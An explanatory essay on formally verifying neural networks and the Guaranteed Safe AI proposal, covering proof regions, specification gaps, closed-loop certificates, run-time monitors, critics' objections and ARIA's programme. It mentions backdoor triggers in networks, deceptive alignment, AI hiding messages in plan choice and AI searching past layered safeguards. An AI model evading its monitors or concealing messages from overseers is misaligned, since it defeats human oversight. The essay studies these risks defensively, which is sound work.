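Even measured by probability, the boxes around images cover very little. A second photograph of the same dog will almost certainly differ from the first by more than 1/255 in at least one pixel, so it falls outside the box. Coverage can be better for systems with few inputs. A controller that reads five numbers may have a known range for each, and X can then include every input it will receive.

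Recorded inputs can provide an estimate of how often inputs fall outside X. If 3,000 inputs drawn independently from actual use all lie in X, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of inputs fall outside it. This holds only while the pattern of use stays the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then become more aggressive around them. An attacker can also choose inputs outside X.

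### Outside the region

A proof about X puts no limit on what the network does elsewhere. To see this, add one unit to the small network:

y′ = y + 1,000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9)

When both inputs lie between −0.9 and 0.9, their sum is at most 1.8, so the new unit outputs 0 and y′ equals y. Anything a verifier proves about y on this region, which is 81% of the square, is therefore also true of y′. But at (1, 1), outside the region, y is 2 and y′ is 102.

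Someone could plant such a trigger deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Inside X, however, a proof is stronger than any test. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well because it detects signs that it is being evaluated. Tests have trouble ruling this out, but a proof covers every input in X, whether or not the input looks like part of a test. If X were the whole square, a verifier checking that y′ is at most 2 would find the trigger at (1, 1).

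### The specification gap

The third premise fails when P differs from what people meant. For example, a hospital might want a scheduling system to get patients treated quickly, and specify that nobody in the waiting room waits more than 30 minutes. A schedule that turns patients away at the door satisfies this. Consistency properties are even further from what people meant, since a network with thoroughly bad values can satisfy them.

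The gap matters more when the system is good at optimising. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose 1% of the schedules that satisfy the specification are harmful, and these score highest on whatever the system maximises. A system that picks one at random gets a harmful schedule 1% of the time. A system that takes the highest-scoring of 500 random schedules gets a harmful one 99.3% of the time, because the 500 almost certainly include at least one. A specification that works for a weak system can therefore fail badly for a strong one, even though both provably satisfy it.

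Language models can help write specifications, but they also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are mostly well formed but often get the meaning wrong. A proof based on a mistranslated specification can give false assurance.

Engineers can sometimes specify what the whole system should do more easily than what the network should do. For example, they can require that a car not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly which pictures show one. A proof of this requirement has to cover the sensors, the brakes and the road as well as the network.

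### From outputs to outcomes

A property can hold for every output while the system as a whole defeats the property's purpose. Even if a network provably never approves a payment above £100, an agent that calls it 1,000 times can still send out £100,000. To prevent this, the program around the network has to limit the total.

Blocking bad steps one at a time has a similar weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably produce a safe result. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 show the same general pattern. For example, an agent could cancel a customer's flight and a safety check could then block the new booking, leaving the customer without a flight.

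### Repeated action

When a network controls a machine, each output changes the situation and therefore the next input, so small errors can grow. If every step multiplies an error by L, the error after n steps is L^n times as large. For L = 1.1, 100 steps multiply the error by about 13,800, turning one millimetre into nearly 14 metres. The machine may leave the region where the proof applies long before then.

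A closed-loop proof covers the network and the machine together. Take a machine whose position x drifts away from 0, while a network supplies a correction u at each step:

next x = 1.1·x + u

Without a correction, the position grows by the factor above. Suppose a verifier proves that for every x between −1 and 1, u is within 0.1 of −0.3·x. The next position is then within 0.1 of 0.8·x, so it lies between −0.9 and 0.9. This is still inside the region that the proof covers, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The output bound for a single step therefore guarantees that the machine never leaves the region.

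The range from −1 to 1 is an invariant, a set that the system never leaves once inside. This establishes the second premise, because the invariant contains every input the loop can produce. A Lyapunov certificate can also show that the system approaches the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Here the certificate is |x|, the distance from zero, which decreases whenever it is above 0.5, because 0.8·|x| + 0.1 is then less than |x|.

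For complicated machines, certificates are hard to find by hand. Abate describes a method that trains a second network to act as the certificate, using sample states of the machine. A solver then checks whether the certificate meets its conditions in every state, not just in the samples. The same training can also produce the controller. If random disturbances affect the machine, other certificates give an upper bound on the probability that it ever leaves the safe region.

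Researchers compare tools for such problems in a yearly competition. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including neural networks that control physical systems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

All closed-loop proofs need a description of how the machine responds, such as the equation above. Engineers have good equations for aircraft. But when a language model sends emails and edits files, its next input depends on other people and software, which nobody has equations for.

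### Checking the region while the system runs

If nobody can prove that the inputs stay in X, a small program can check each one as it arrives. The network handles inputs in X, and the rest go to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a refusal or a person. This makes the second premise true for every input that reaches the network.

Such a check must be fast, which is easy if X is a box, because the program only compares each number with two limits. The sensors must also be accurate enough. If a reading can be off by 0.05 and the property concerns the machine's true position, the program should accept only readings at least 0.05 inside the limits. X must also be large enough to be useful. With boxes of 1/255 around known images, nearly every new photograph would fall outside X and go to the fallback.

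The fallback has to be safe from whatever state the system is in when it switches. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a stop. The system must also switch early enough for the backup to work.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann, describes a design that meets this last requirement. The design, called the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a cautious one. In the example above, the verified network can serve as the cautious controller, since it keeps x between −1 and 1 from any starting point in that range. A more capable, unverified controller can then run the machine most of the time. Before each step, a monitor calculates where the unverified controller's correction would take the machine, and the verified network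 acts instead if the result is out of range. The machine therefore stays in range whatever the unverified controller outputs. For example, at x = 0.9, a correction of 0.2 would give 1.1·0.9 + 0.2 = 1.19, which is out of range, so the verified network takes over and brings x to between 0.62 and 0.82.

The guarantee depends on how well the equation describes the machine. If the machine drifts by a factor of 1.3 per step, even the verified network can let it move from 1 to 1.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1. A monitor can reduce this risk by comparing predicted positions with observed ones and switching to another backup when they disagree.

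*Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls run-time monitoring the most mature approach for agents based on language models, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Run-time monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a few steps at a time.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these ideas in a proposal they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

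| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | formal rules whose every part people have audited |
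| Verifier | shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | a standard set of tests | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

A verifier needs a world model to relate inputs not only to outputs but also to outcomes, such as whether a plan for a power grid causes a blackout. The verifier can check each output before anything acts on it, so nobody has to understand or verify the AI that produced it. This avoids most of the obstacles to verifying a frontier model's weights.

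Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building, reporting that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

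They also give reasons to think the approach is feasible. A world model may be much simpler than the system that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. A short program can check a proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI systems that search for proofs, and those systems could be limited to mathematics during the search.

Another advantage is that regulators and the public can inspect a written specification and challenge its assumptions. Rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Developers could also reuse a specification and a world model for new systems, which would reduce the work needed for each proof.

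### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson criticised the proposal in an essay. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library, criticised it in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann's essay responds to both.

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both object that proving something about a world model does not prove it about the world. Dickson argues that such a proof can only concern a simplified and uncertain picture of reality. Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal just replaces the problem with another, showing that the model matches reality. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

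Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be correct. For example, it might predict only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is an over-approximation, so a proof about it holds in reality as long as reality stays within the possibilities the model allows. She adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

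Her reply is logically sound, but the hardest step depends on evidence rather than proof. A theorem can link a network to its simplified model because both are mathematical objects, but no theorem links a model of a power grid to the grid itself. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can carry over into decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites methods that learn world models with a measurable error.

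Dickson also expects guarantees to last only for short periods. A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows why time matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Ammann answers that guarantees over short periods can be enough. A cautious backup controller only has to take over before recovery becomes impossible, and operators can approve a system for a limited time and require a new proof before extending it. This works where a safe backup exists, as for many machines.

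The critics are especially sceptical of a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and Dickson argues that predicting how a virus affects people would require simulating a whole body. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, and the specification would still be incomplete, because DNA can be dangerous in other ways, such as by enabling bacteria to produce a toxin. Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current abilities.

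Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify. This is a strong objection to proofs about a whole language model, but in Guaranteed Safe AI the verifier can check the model's outputs instead of its weights.

Dickson accepts that AI may help find proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are harder, and that AI capable of those would arrive too late to help. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and point out gaps in specifications, while people check the results. Recent work supports their shared view that AI may help find proofs. UA.News reports in *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* that Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove important properties of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. People still contributed and reviewed the work at key stages. The proofs covered only parts of the protocol,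 which is also much easier to specify than harm to people.

Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, but this also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to plans to build verified software tools instead of general AI. He thinks machine learning would outcompete such tools at the tasks it does best. He also argues that a tool that gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a loop that carries out the advice. Ammann does not claim that Guaranteed Safe AI solves alignment in general, and she does not recommend it for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. She thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and critical software, and that many narrow applications together could make society much harder to attack. That is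 a reason to value narrow guarantees, but they do not stop anyone from running an unverified agent elsewhere.

### Judging programs before they run

AI agents often act by writing code, so a gatekeeper has to decide which programs may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no gatekeeper can have checkable evidence for every safe program and no unsafe one. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved.

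The general proof uses the same trick. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs it and then performs the forbidden action. This program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A gatekeeper with evidence for every safe program could therefore confirm that each endless computation never ends, which is impossible. An unsafe program can always be detected by running it in isolation for long enough. Judging only the first T steps makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always right needs about T steps for some programs, so checking them takes almost as long as running them.

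This doesn't rule out a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper is allowed to refuse safe programs. It can require a proof with every program, in which case it would refuse the Goldbach program until someone proves the conjecture. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. That is less reassuring if the programs are written by an AI that may be working against the gatekeeper.

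Even an acceptable plan could contain a hidden message, for example in the order of its steps. If 1,000 different plans were acceptable, the AI's choice among them could convey about 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI can then convey only one bit, by giving the plan or withholding it.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would control the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the first nine application projects, one on AI that automates business processes and the other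 on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme has since changed direction because AI advanced faster than the programme had expected and an international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann has replaced David Dalrymple, now an adviser, as programme director. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and teams to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

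The original programme aimed to control what a powerful AI may do, while the new one mainly uses AI to produce software that withstands attacks. Such software can limit the damage a misaligned AI causes, but it does not make the AI act as intended. The new programme keeps part of the earlier idea, since it still plans to certify systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In 2024 they wrote that safety checks on frontier models relied on independent testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. In 2026, there is still no proof about a frontier model's learned behaviour for all prompts, so a safety case has to rely on tests, and on monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

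### What bounded proofs deliver

A proof can rule out a specified failure everywhere in the region it covers. For 42 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, no input in the verified region makes the network output "clear of conflict", even if an attacker chooses the input. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar goals outside neural networks, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that provably block anyone without the right credentials from logging in. These goals are realistic because listing forbidden sequences is much easier than defining harm.

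Verified components can also limit what an AI can do. A verified program that caps total payments works the same way whichever model sends the requests, so it needs no new proof when a developer replaces the model. Such components can withstand serious attacks. According to Ammann, seL4, a verified operating-system core, held up when experts repeatedly attacked real systems that used it, including a manned helicopter.

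Combining safeguards helps if they fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would then fail together once in a million. But an AI that searches for a way past both can make them fail together far more often, so relying on the one-in-a-million figure requires evidence that the failures are independent.

When a proof fails, the verifier may return a counterexample that developers can use. The DeepMind system identified known flaws in older versions of Signal. Sometimes the counterexample shows that the network is fine but the specification is wrong, as with one ACAS Xu property, and people then have to decide what they want the network to do.
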